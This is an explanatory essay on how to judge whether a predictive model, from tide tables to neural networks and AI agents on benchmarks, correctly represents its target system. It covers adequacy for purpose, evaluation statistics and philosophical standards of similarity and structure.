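# How to judge whether a predictive model correctly represents its target system

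## Predictive models, target systems and the meanings of "representation"

A predictive model is a procedure that uses information about a system to estimate something its user does not yet know, such as tomorrow's temperature, the shape of a protein or the next move in a game. The part of the world that the model is about is its target system. Many such models are now very accurate, especially neural networks fitted to large amounts of data. Some of these models are also right about how their targets work, but a model can give correct outputs for reasons that have little to do with what goes on in its target. Measuring accuracy alone is often not enough to distinguish the two cases.

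Tide tables are an old and well-understood example. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) still predicts tides by a nineteenth-century method, which NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* describes. The height of the water at time $t$ is a mean level plus a sum of 37 cosine curves:

$$h = H_0 + \sum fH\cos[at + (V_0+u) - K]$$

The speed $a of each curve and the corrections $f$ and $(V_0+u)$ for the year and the starting time come from astronomy. The largest lunar curve, for instance, peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, because a place on Earth needs the extra 50 minutes to catch up with the Moon. The size $H$ and the lag $K$ of each curve come from the port's tide gauge. They require at least thirty days of readings, and observing all 37 curves directly requires a full year. To predict the tide, one adds up the same curves for a future date.

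Zetler (1982), in *State of the Art in Tide Predictions*, calls the method "purely empirical" and finds "little geophysical enlightenment" in it. The method gives reasonably good predictions wherever past observations exist, provided the local sea floor has not changed. The formula does not include depth. Instead, the fitted values of $H$ and $K$ combine the effect of depth with those of the channel's width, its roughness and the shape of the coast. So an engineer cannot use the table, however accurate, to find out how dredging would change the tides.

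In *The effect of channel deepening on tides and storm surge*, Familkhalili and Talke (2016) studied Wilmington, North Carolina, where they recovered gauge records going back to the 1880s. Since then, the shipping channel had been dredged from about 7 metres deep to 15.5. The mean tidal range had doubled to 1.55 metres in the city but had grown by only 0.07 metres near the river's mouth. (Knowable Magazine reports a similar doubling at Jacksonville, Florida, also on a dredged river.) To explain the change, they simulated water moving along a simplified channel. Their model includes depth explicitly, and friction with the bed weakens the tide less as the water gets deeper. They tuned the friction until the simulated tide matched observations from 1976. Then they gave the channel its 1888 and 2015 dimensions without changing the friction, and the simulated tides agreed well with the gauges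 in both periods.

They could also use this model to estimate how high a worst-case hurricane would push the water in each channel, which no tide record shows. Their estimate rose from 3.8 metres to 5.6. That figure is less well supported than the tidal result, because no storm of that strength has struck the area in the past century to check it against.

A year of new readings after the dredging would make the tide table accurate again, but the table provides no way to work out the changed tides beforehand.

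### Fitting and scoring a learned model

A learned model is one whose parameters are fitted to data rather than derived from theory. The tide table is a small model that is only partly learned. Its frequencies come from astronomy, but the modern procedure, as Zetler explains, fits 75 numbers (two for each curve and one for the mean level) by minimizing the squared differences between calculated and recorded heights. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, often billions, and usually nobody supplies the equivalent of the astronomical frequencies.

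Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, sets out the usual procedure. Researchers assemble a training dataset of inputs $X$ paired with outputs $Y$. The network passes each input through a series of layers, and every unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the final output falls from the recorded one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps, over and over, to bring down the average loss, or risk:

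$$\text{risk of } \hat f \;=\; \text{average of } \mathcal{L}\big(\hat f(x),\, y\big) \text{ over cases } (x, y) \text{ drawn from } P$$

Here $\hat f$ is the function the network computes, and $P$ is the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of cases from which the training data came. Two functions that give the same outputs on every case in $P$ have the same risk, whatever they do elsewhere and however they arrive at their outputs. Minimizing risk therefore cannot, by itself, pick out the function that works the way the target does.

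A network with enough weights can memorise its training data, so researchers measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which it was not trained on. These usually come from the same distribution as the training examples, which limits what a good score can mean. A table fitted to Wilmington's tides in 1888 would very likely have passed a check against the gauge in 1889. That check would have shown that the fit was not just a product of one year's weather, but not how the tides would behave in a deeper channel.

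### Two senses of "representation"

People say that a model represents a harbour and that a pattern of activity inside a network represents the edge of an object. Duede argues that these are different claims and that treating them as the same causes much confusion. In the relational sense, a whole model stands for a target, roughly as a map stands for a city. Philosophers of science mostly have this sense in mind, though they disagree about what the relation consists in. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state of a brain or a network that has identifiable effects on what the system does.

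Neural networks obviously contain representations in the functional sense. Duede argues that they also represent in the relational sense, because people take a network's input and output numbers to denote measured features of some real system, such as heights in centimetres or weights in kilograms, so the network has a target. It remains open how much of what lies between input and output also stands for anything in that target.

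Researchers can easily move from the functional sense to the relational one without noticing. Duede discusses a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat taken in or given off when a compound forms) from the elements they contain. Its developers found that activity in the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. The grouping is an interesting fact about the network because chemists sort the elements in the same way. But it does not establish that the later layers combine those groups as chemistry does, and Duede sees no independent reason to assume so.

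Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representation" in a relaxed version of the functional sense. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), they mean an internal encoding of data that the model can use for some operation. Landau and Keren accept this usage in engineering. Philosophers of mind require more of a representation, because they want to know what determines the content of an internal state. A state might become active whenever a dog is in view and also, in poor light, when a horse is. It may represent dogs and be wrong about the horse, or it may represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be wrong. The correlation is the same either way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It matters for judging correctness because a state can't count as mistaken until something determines what it is about.

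*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by sorting the ways in which different fields use the word "representation". In the loosest use, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes will reach left for an object on the right. We want to say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is, but its states carry just as much information about the object as before, so the loosest use cannot count this as an error. Stricter uses require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later stages can exploit. (The signal leaving the retina contains an object's identity, but it needs much more processing before anything can act on that information.) The strictest use requires that the system actually rely on the state. According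 to *Representation biases* (2025), many neuroscientists in practice call a pattern of activity a representation if they can reliably decode the expected content from it and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read some quantity off a network's activity, tests only the first of these conditions.

Landau and Keren apply this to the prominent Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Large networks with different designs and training data tend to place the same pairs of inputs close together. According to the hypothesis, this happens because the networks are all approximating one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence fits a much weaker conclusion, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also point to follow-up work from 2026 in which many of the reported similarities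 disappeared once the researchers corrected for the larger number of chance matches that bigger networks produce, though some local similarity remained. Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show that either represents reality correctly, because they could share a mistake.

### Whether a model represents, whether it is accurate, whether it is useful

Someone who asks "Is this a good representation?" may be asking whether the model represents the target at all, whether it does so accurately, or whether it is useful. The answers are fairly independent.

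The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) distinguishes whether a model represents something from whether it does so accurately. A model that gets its target wrong still represents it. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom, for example, was about atoms but was wrong about them. Models of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, have no real target to be right or wrong about. A learned model can have a real target and still be inaccurate, though people often assume otherwise. A network trained on planetary orbits is about planets, but it may have captured nothing about how they move.

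Accuracy also differs from usefulness. Physicists used to simulate fluids with lattice gas automata, in which time advances in discrete steps and everything sits on the points of a grid. Real fluids don't work this way, but the simulations could replace others that needed much more computation. A faithful model can also be useless. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that a hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and has no use for a particle-by-particle simulation. They think cognitive neuroscientists would do better to treat world models as maps for action than as mirrors of nature, and that two systems with different needs may have different but equally good world models.

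That may well be right for bats and bees, but some uses of a model depend on its accuracy. A ship's pilot can rely on the tide table without caring why it works, whereas the dredging engineer needs a model that is right about depth. Philosophers discuss this dependence on goals and users as adequacy for purpose.

Whether a model is accurate also depends on which aspect of the target it is meant to describe, and in how much detail. Familkhalili and Talke's model of the Cape Fear River at Wilmington has a straight coastline and a smooth, bell-shaped channel. Its friction setting is so high that they suspect it compensates for marsh plants and other roughness they left out. The model correctly represents how tidal range responds to channel depth, as far as the gauge data allow us to judge, but it misrepresents the river bed, and its friction value in particular does not measure what its name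 suggests.

Duede places models on a scale from fine-grained, where most of a model's parts have a meaning in terms of the target, to highly idealised, where few do. A model's place on the scale can change with the target. The Ising model, a grid of sites that each take one of two values, is highly idealised for some of the systems physicists apply it to and relatively fine-grained for certain crystals.

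### State, world model, inductive bias and intervention

Two games of noughts and crosses can reach the same board through different sequences of moves. In one, X takes the centre, O the top left corner, and X the bottom right corner. In the other, X takes the bottom right corner first and the centre second, with O's move the same. The same legal moves can follow in both games. The board and whose turn it is make up the state of the game. A system's state is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine what it can do next, or the probabilities of what it will do next. For two bodies orbiting each other under Newton's laws, the state consists of their relative positions, relative velocities and masses.

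"World model" is a more troublesome term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the concept as still loosely defined. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term for an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve it for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model transitions between states (including those under interventions, where relevant) and generate testable predictions.

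A less demanding definition is easier to use when judging a predictor. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of states $\Phi$ together with a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input to a state. A dataset is consistent with the world model if every output depends on its input only through the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. On this definition, the investigator specifies the world model in advance, and a network may or may not have learned it.

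Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, prefer to look for the world model inside the network. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network contains that model if a simple function can read the position from its internal activity, and if further conditions rule out trivial cases, such as data from which the same function could have read the position directly. Li and colleagues do not accept perfect performance as proof, because a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a long table, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game.

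The lookup table also fails on the thinner definition, but the failure shows only when the table is given something new to learn. Suppose its entry for the first of the two games above gains the fact that a particular player tends to win from there. The table stores the two games as unrelated sequences, so the fact does not carry over to the second. A learner that had picked up the state would apply the fact to both games at once. A learner's inductive bias is the kinds of pattern it tends to settle on when it has few data. Every learner has one, since a handful of examples never determines what to predict for the next case. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem here: averaged over every function that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better than any other, so an algorithm that does well on some problems must lean towards the functions that suit those problems.

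Kepler and Newton illustrate the difference. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly but did not explain them or extend to other problems. Newton's laws yielded the ellipses and also applied to other forces and motions.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system or model, made to see the effect. Dredging a channel changes the target, although harbour authorities rarely do it as an experiment. Setting the depth in a simulation to 7 metres instead of 15.5 changes the model. When a part of the model corresponds to a part of the target, an investigator can change both and compare the responses. The Wilmington simulation passed a historical version of this comparison. A tide table can't be tested this way because none of its 75 fitted numbers corresponds to the depth of the channel.

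## State the claim and the evidence it requires

Leaving out depth is a fault in the tide table only if someone claims that the table does more than predict. A year of gauge readings would thoroughly test the claim that the table gives the time and height of high water at Wilmington while the channel stays as it is. The same readings would provide almost no evidence about whether the model captures how depth affects the tide. The wording of a claim determines which observations could count for or against it, so anyone judging the model has to settle the wording first.

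The table lists seven claims about predictive models, roughly from least to most demanding. In the third, "runs freely" means that the model continues from its own earlier outputs, with no new data from the target to correct it.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts cases like the training data | Accuracy on enough held-out cases from the same source | Accuracy on a fresh sample clearly below the stated level |
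| It predicts under new conditions | Accuracy on cases from those conditions, which the claim has to name | Errors beyond the stated tolerance once conditions change |
| It reproduces the target's behaviour when it runs freely | Long runs with the same typical patterns, extremes and frequencies as the target | Runs that drift, or settle into behaviour the target never shows |
| It responds correctly to interventions | The same change, made in model and target, has effects of the same direction and size | A wrong response where investigators know the target's response |
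| It follows the target's states and laws | Histories that lead to one state get the same predictions, and what the model learns about a state carries over to every route into it | Different predictions from one state, or new predictions that fit some other law |
| It has parts that correspond to the target's parts | Investigators can find the part, and altering it changes the output as altering its counterpart would change the target | Investigators can read the quantity off the model, but altering it makes no difference |
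| It explains the target | Evidence that the factors the model singles out do make the difference, in a form that people can follow | The behaviour stays the same in the target when the supposed cause is absent |

Evidence for one claim about a model is not enough to establish another. A model can even satisfy a demanding claim and fail an easier one. For example, a simulation with the right laws of motion for the atmosphere will forecast badly from poor starting measurements. The Wilmington simulation gave the right response to a change of depth, even though its friction value does not correspond to the roughness of the river bed.

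*Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose* (Jacquart 2016) distinguishes claims about how far a model resembles its target from claims about whether it is an adequate tool for answering a question. Jacquart argues that extending a model to a new domain depends on the resemblance. If that is right, the second claim in the table requires more than a good score in the old conditions. It requires either a test of the model in the new conditions or evidence that the model resembles its target in the respects that matter there.

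The requirement in the last row applies to the people who use the model as well as to the model. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that a good theory has to help us understand and manage the world as well as get the facts right. A model might get every observable fact right and still do little for anyone's understanding.

Loose wording hides which row a person has in mind. "The model has learned how the estuary works" could mean any of the last four. A testable version names the quantity, the range of conditions and the error it allows. For example: "For channel depths between 7 and 15.5 metres, the simulated mean tidal range at Wilmington is within 10 centimetres of the measured one." One well-measured year with a discrepancy of 30 centimetres would defeat that. It helps to write the defeating result down before running the test,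 because afterwards it is always possible to shrink the claim until the failure falls outside it. (Words such as "reasons" or "understands" bring a further difficulty, since people disagree about what a test of them measures.)

### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) proposes that we test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, instead of treating a good fit with observations as confirmation of the model itself. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had already warned in 1994 that a good fit gives a model only partial support, but Parker objects to the idea of confirming the model at all. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false as a full account of the target, because they have simplified some things and left out others, so Parker sees little point in trying to confirm it. People who think the data have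 confirmed the model may also trust its other outputs, where the simplifications could matter a great deal.

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate *in an instance* if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. If a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and reaches the correct answer, the model was adequate in that instance, even if similar studies of other changes in the climate would often have gone wrong. A model is adequate *in a type of use* if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center run by their usual procedure, in a climate like today's and without power cuts, to predict whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. The required likelihood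 depends on what is at stake.

A model can succeed once by luck, but Parker thinks it implausible that one could do so across a broad type of use. Parker suggests that a reliable storm-surge model may owe its reliability partly to representing the relevant physical processes accurately enough. Inferring accurate representation from reliability needs more care with learned models. The tide table is also reliable, but only while the channel keeps its shape. Reliability shows that something in the model suits the type of use, but not what that something is.

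Parker speaks of fitness when a purpose can be achieved to different degrees. For example, one teaching model is fitter than another if using it would nearly always increase students' knowledge of geography more.

Whether a model is adequate depends jointly on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the purpose. A model can match its target well and still fail because of one of the others. Parker gives three examples. Vibration in the room can disrupt a delicate physical model. Equations can be so complicated that users cannot pick out the explanation they contain. A forecasting model can have a simplification that amplifies errors common in its starting data, though the same model might forecast well with a better method of estimating the starting conditions.

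Parker's real-world example is a model of the Rhine delta that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues used to compare water policies to the end of this century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, fast enough for them to try many policies within a five-year programme, and clear enough for the people affected to explore the options themselves.

Some purposes restrict how the user may achieve them. A forecaster may want to predict an event "for roughly the right reasons", which Parker takes to mean that the prediction took account of the main factors that determine whether the event occurs. For such a purpose, it matters again whether the model represents its target correctly. A count of correct predictions cannot show that the forecaster has achieved this purpose, because the count would be the same if the reasons were wrong. Showing this requires evidence of the kinds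 lower in the table, about interventions, states or parts.

### Evidence of adequacy, and objections to the standard

An evaluator can begin with how the model is built. For example, an evaluator can tell without running a climate model that it can't show how ocean currents will change if its ocean is a motionless slab. The evaluator can then check how well the model's components perform, and after that test the whole model. Parker calls a test direct when it samples the type of use in question, as when an operator checks a wind-power model's forecasts against the turbines' output. The strength of a direct test depends on the size of the sample and on whether the sample is random or unusually easy.

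A direct test is often impossible or undesirable. A model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor has to be tested with other materials in other places, and success on flat ground is weak evidence if the reactor stands among hills. Haasnoot's group could not wait until the end of the century to test their model, so they compared parts of it with past observations and checked whether its responses to changes in the dikes looked plausible to experts and stakeholders. Expert judgments of plausibility have some value, but they mostly catch absurd responses. Parker also notes that the group did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

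According to Parker, judging a model's adequacy differs from judging its accuracy in several ways. The evaluator must consider more than how well the model matches its target. The model's parts can't always be judged one at a time, because a large error in one may cancel an error in another, or a later correction may remove it. For the same reason, we can't infer from a model's adequacy alone how well its intermediate results should match observations. We first need a hypothesis about how the model succeeds, such as whether all its errors are small or large ones cancel. Finally, an adequate model may perform worse in a slightly different setting, whereas an accurate representation should match accurate observations wherever we test it.

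Cancelling errors are a particular worry for learned models because training selects for a small final error, regardless of how it arises. The errors may no longer cancel when conditions change.

One of the four objections Parker answers is that the standard is too demanding. Joel Katzav doubts that anyone can establish whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change to within a stated margin, and proposes asking only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, though an easier one, and that switching to an easier purpose is sensible when evidence for the harder one is lacking. This seems right, provided that the people who receive the results are told about the switch.

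Some critics object to judging models by whether they are "adequate for purpose" because scientists sometimes want only an accurate representation. Defenders correctly reply that accurate representation can be a purpose too. But when it is, "adequate for purpose" doesn't specify what to look for, so we need a separate account of what makes a representation accurate.

A third objection is that, on this view, a faithful model can be judged inadequate because of its users' failings. Parker answers that the model is judged inadequate only for those uses, and that scientists often need to know whether a model will work with the imperfect methods they have. The remedy may well be to improve the method.

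The last objection is that this view makes accuracy look no more important than convenience, and that accuracy is all that will matter once there is enough computing power. Parker agrees that high-fidelity models are desirable for many purposes, but expects human cognitive limits to remain after computing power is no longer scarce. For now, a model that takes too long to run can stop a project just as a wrong one can.

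### When the data come from someone else

The data used to train and test a model can also be inadequate. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the account to data models, meaning datasets, graphs and other products of processing data. In their example, wind keeps some rain out of a gauge. A meteorologist adds up a year of readings and gets within 8% of the true rainfall. The readings were adequate for estimating rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. The same readings may be adequate for estimating it to within 5% if the meteorologist also has wind records and a reliable formula for how much rain the wind keeps out.

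In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can fail as a standard for evaluation when the people who use data are not the people who generated it. Wallis bases the argument on microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of microbial communities, and distinguishes three senses of "data model".

Such a separation could cause trouble for learned models, whose developers often train them on data that others prepared. Whoever cleans a dataset decides what to discard without knowing every later purpose, and a later user may not know what is missing. Bokulich and Parker could reply that the data either are or are not adequate for the user's purpose, whether or not anyone can tell. That reply saves the definition, but Wallis's challenge is about evaluation, and the reply does not help someone decide whether to use the data.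 At the least, a claim about a learned model should name the record that served as the truth. A network that matches uncorrected rain gauges, for example, has learned to predict gauge readings that omit rain lost to wind.

### At least once, usually, always, never

Any claim in the table also needs a word for how often it holds. One success shows that a model can do something at least once. Showing that it "usually" succeeds requires a sample. A single failure disproves "always succeeds" or its equivalent, "never fails". Testing can establish that claim only by covering every possible case, though a mathematical proof about the model can sometimes establish it without exhaustive testing.

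These words come apart quickly in practice. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, which rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. The paper works out its chances over three independent tries:

$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\% \text{ (at least one success)}, \qquad 0.7^3 \approx 34\% \text{ (three successes)}$$

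An agent can look almost perfect or rather poor, depending on which score its developer reports. On the coding-agent benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents solved two to three times as many tasks in at least one of three tries as they did in all three.

An average over different tasks does not determine either figure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with two tasks. It succeeds 20% of the time on the first, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on the second, so its average is 35%. Cubing that average gives about a 4% chance of succeeding three times in a row on the same task, but the correct figure is 13%, nearly all of it from the easier task.

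They also separate two sources of error in a measured average. With $M$ tasks drawn at random and $N$ tries at each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}$$

where $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that rate between tasks. Only the second term shrinks with more tries. For 50 tasks drawn from the mixture above, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with one try at each. A hundred tries at each bring it down to 3.7, and further tries hardly help. If the 50 tasks are unrepresentative to begin with, more tries don't correct that at all.

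Claims that something never happens usually rest on a run of trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large $n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without complications. No failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1%. This result is compatible with both a model that never fails and one that fails once in every 120 uses. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a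 failure.

The bound also holds only for trials of the same kind, so 300 forecasts of ordinary weather without a failure put no limit on how often a model fails in hurricanes. The trials have to be independent too. If the 300 are ten situations, each repeated 30 times with the same outcome every time, they provide only ten separate pieces of evidence, and the exact bound is about 26%.

### Forty-nine physics problems out of fifty

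*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Many were variations on published work, such as a calculation about black holes moved from five dimensions to four. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could search the web and write and run programs. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 a problem.

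For a score of 49 out of 50, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a success rate between 94% and 102%, though no rate can exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, which is inaccurate when the sample is small or the score is close to 0 or 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson gives about 89% to 99.9% for the same score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that this method almost always reaches the intended 95%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 89.5% to 99.6%, so the choice makes little difference here.

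The result strongly supports the claim that Astra usually gets well-defined calculations like these right on its first try, since even the lower end of the interval is close to 90%. Astra doesn't always get them right, though. It failed on one problem, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved that problem either. The result can't show how consistently Astra would solve any one problem, because the team ran each agent only once under each condition.

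It is also weaker evidence about which agent is better. Astra solved all 46 problems that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the agents were equally good and differed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three one time in four.

The phrase "calculations like these" also needs care, because the organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields lend themselves to checkable calculations more than others. Several of the problems on electronic structure were linked, and a sign error that another agent made early on spread through the set. The interval assumes 50 independent draws from a wider population of problems, so it understates the real uncertainty about physics calculations in general.

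Chandra and colleagues do not claim that Astra can do physics research on its own. Research also involves choosing a question, turning it into a calculation and changing course when the calculation proves too hard, and in their experience current agents are not good at this. A claim about end-to-end research needs its own evidence, and *FrontierPhysics* (2026) is a separate benchmark aimed at that kind of research.

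The score is even weaker evidence about whether the network follows the states and laws of the systems in the problems, because the team graded only final answers. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, from which the team infers that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Recalling the right formula and applying it correctly is a legitimate way to solve a physics problem. But where Astra wrote a program to solve the equations, the program, not the network, computed how the physical system changed from one state to the next. The reference answers were also experts' calculations rather than measurements, so agreement with them shows that an agent can work out what a theory implies but doesn't show whether the theory is true of nature.

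At first the team marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A mismatch between a model and its answer key can therefore come from an error in either. The interval of 89% to 99.9% allows for chance in the sample of problems, but not for mistakes in the key. The team also could not rule out that some solutions had leaked, because some experts had used AI tools to work on their problems. But the faulty solutions are evidence against leaks as the explanation for the high score, since an agent that was repeating a leaked answer would have repeated its error.

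Checking answers only when the model and the key disagree can miss errors they share. Such errors are probably rare, because the problems had numerical answers that are hard to reach by chance, but an agent and an expert who both adapt the same published formula could make the same mistake. Having other experts rework a random sample of the problems, including some on which Astra and the key agreed, would show how often that happens.

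## Choose a standard of correct representation

A model's test answers can be checked against an answer key, but no key exists for whether it correctly represents how a city or an estuary works, so a judge first has to decide what counts as correct. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards. Most were developed to explain what makes a model a representation of its target at all, but each also implies what makes that representation accurate.

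Many of these philosophers have tried out their views on one model from the 1970s. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a city could become racially segregated even if none of its residents strongly wanted that. He put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to represent residents of two groups. A resident is content if at least 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group, which means three out of eight when all the surrounding squares are full. Residents take turns, and a discontented one moves to the nearest empty square. *Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) shows a computer version with 2,000 residents scattered at random over a 51-by-51 grid. After 14 steps, the residents had stopped moving and the grid had separated into clusters.

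No city is much like this model. As Sullivan points out in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, its residents can move at no cost, take any empty space, face no institutional racism, and care about only one thing. So either the model misrepresents cities, or a model can represent a city correctly without closely resembling it.

### Similarity

According to Ronald Giere, a scientist who uses a model hypothesizes that it resembles the target in certain respects and to certain degrees. The model is accurate to the extent that the hypothesis is true.

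Giere included the scientist because resemblance alone can't make one thing represent another. If a scale model resembles a ship, the ship also resembles the scale model, but the ship doesn't represent the model. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though the ant hasn't drawn him. Requiring a model to resemble its target in the relevant respects would also rule out misrepresentation, because a model that got those respects wrong wouldn't represent the target at all.

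Giere's version avoids these problems because the scientist decides what the model is about and the hypothesis can be false. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, who defend a rival account, object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that similarity then no longer explains why the model represents anything, and is at most a style of representation or a standard of accuracy. That weakens similarity as a theory of representation, but someone who already knows what a model is about needs only the standard of accuracy to judge it.

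A vaguer worry is that any two things resemble each other in some respect. Nelson Goodman's example was a green square, a red square and a red circle, where no pair is obviously the most alike. Weisberg's answer is to make the scientist list which respects count. He adapts a formula from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in *Features of Similarity* (1977) defined similarity by the features that two things share and the features that only one of them has. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, and the formula allows for this by weighting the two sets of unshared features differently.

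Weisberg divides the listed features into attributes and mechanisms. Attributes are properties and patterns, such as the size of the clusters. Mechanisms are the processes that generate them, such as the rule for when residents move. Let $M_a$ and $M_m$ be the model's attributes and mechanisms, and $T_a$ and $T_m$ the target's. With a weight on each term, the score is

$$S = \frac{\theta|M_a \cap T_a| + \rho|M_m \cap T_m|}{\theta|M_a \cap T_a| + \rho|M_m \cap T_m| + \alpha|M_a - T_a| + \beta|M_m - T_m| + \gamma|T_a - M_a| + \delta|T_m - M_m|}$$

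Here $|M_a \cap T_a|$ is the number of attributes that the model and target share, and $|M_a - T_a|$ is the number that only the model has. A score of 1 means the two match on every feature that carries weight. Weisberg also weights especially important features more heavily, but the example below omits this.

Suppose a researcher compares a real city with Schelling's checkerboard and with a detailed model of its housing market. The counts are invented.

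| Features | Checkerboard | Housing-market model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes shared with the city | 6 | 4 |
| Attributes only in the model | 2 | 4 |
| Attributes only in the city | 4 | 6 |
| Mechanisms shared with the city | 1 | 4 |
| Mechanisms only in the model | 3 | 1 |
| Mechanisms only in the city | 4 | 1 |

The researcher may only want to show that some plausible mechanism could produce the city's pattern. Weisberg calls this how-possibly modelling. For this purpose he ignores mechanisms altogether and compares the shared attributes with those that only the model has ($\theta = \alpha = 1$, all other weights 0):

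$$\text{checkerboard: } \frac{6}{6+2} = 0.75, \qquad \text{housing market: } \frac{4}{4+4} = 0.50$$

If the researcher instead wants to know what drives segregation in this city, mechanisms matter most. Giving each mechanism a weight of 3 and each attribute a weight of 1 produces

$$\text{checkerboard: } \frac{6+3}{9+2+9+4+12} = 0.25, \qquad \text{housing market: } \frac{4+12}{16+4+3+6+3} = 0.50$$

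The ranking reversed even though the models and the city stayed the same. Weisberg sees this as an advantage, because scientists who agree on all the facts do judge the same model differently when their goals differ.

The scores also depend on choices that are harder to defend. It isn't obvious why attributes a model leaves out shouldn't count against it in how-possibly modelling. Counting them would lower the checkerboard's score from 0.75 to 0.50. Splitting one shared attribute, "has clusters", into small, medium and large clusters would raise the 0.75 to 0.80 without improving the model. A model also seldom has exactly the same feature as its target. If its typical cluster holds 40 households and the city's holds 43, the researcher has to decide whether to count the feature as shared.

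Weisberg replies that a field's practice settles which features to list, and that background theory indicates the weights where it is strong enough. Where it isn't, as in much of biology and social science, he expects reasonable disagreement and thinks stating the weights helps people negotiate it. That seems right, but it means the formula records a judgment more than it measures something. A judge who uses it should write down the features and weights before scoring, and distrust any ranking that a small change in them would reverse.

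### Shared structure

Other philosophers ignore what a model's parts are like and look at how they are arranged. They borrow the mathematical notion of a structure, which is a set of objects together with relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects pair off one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the second. On the simplest structural standard, a model is correct if it is isomorphic to its target. Anything true of the model's structure is then also true of the target's.

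This standard is all-or-nothing, and many good models fail it. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) give the example of the Ising model, which physicists use to study how a metal becomes magnetic. The model has infinitely many sites and a metal bar has finitely many molecules, so they can't be paired one to one. Yet physicists have learned a great deal from the model about how such changes happen.

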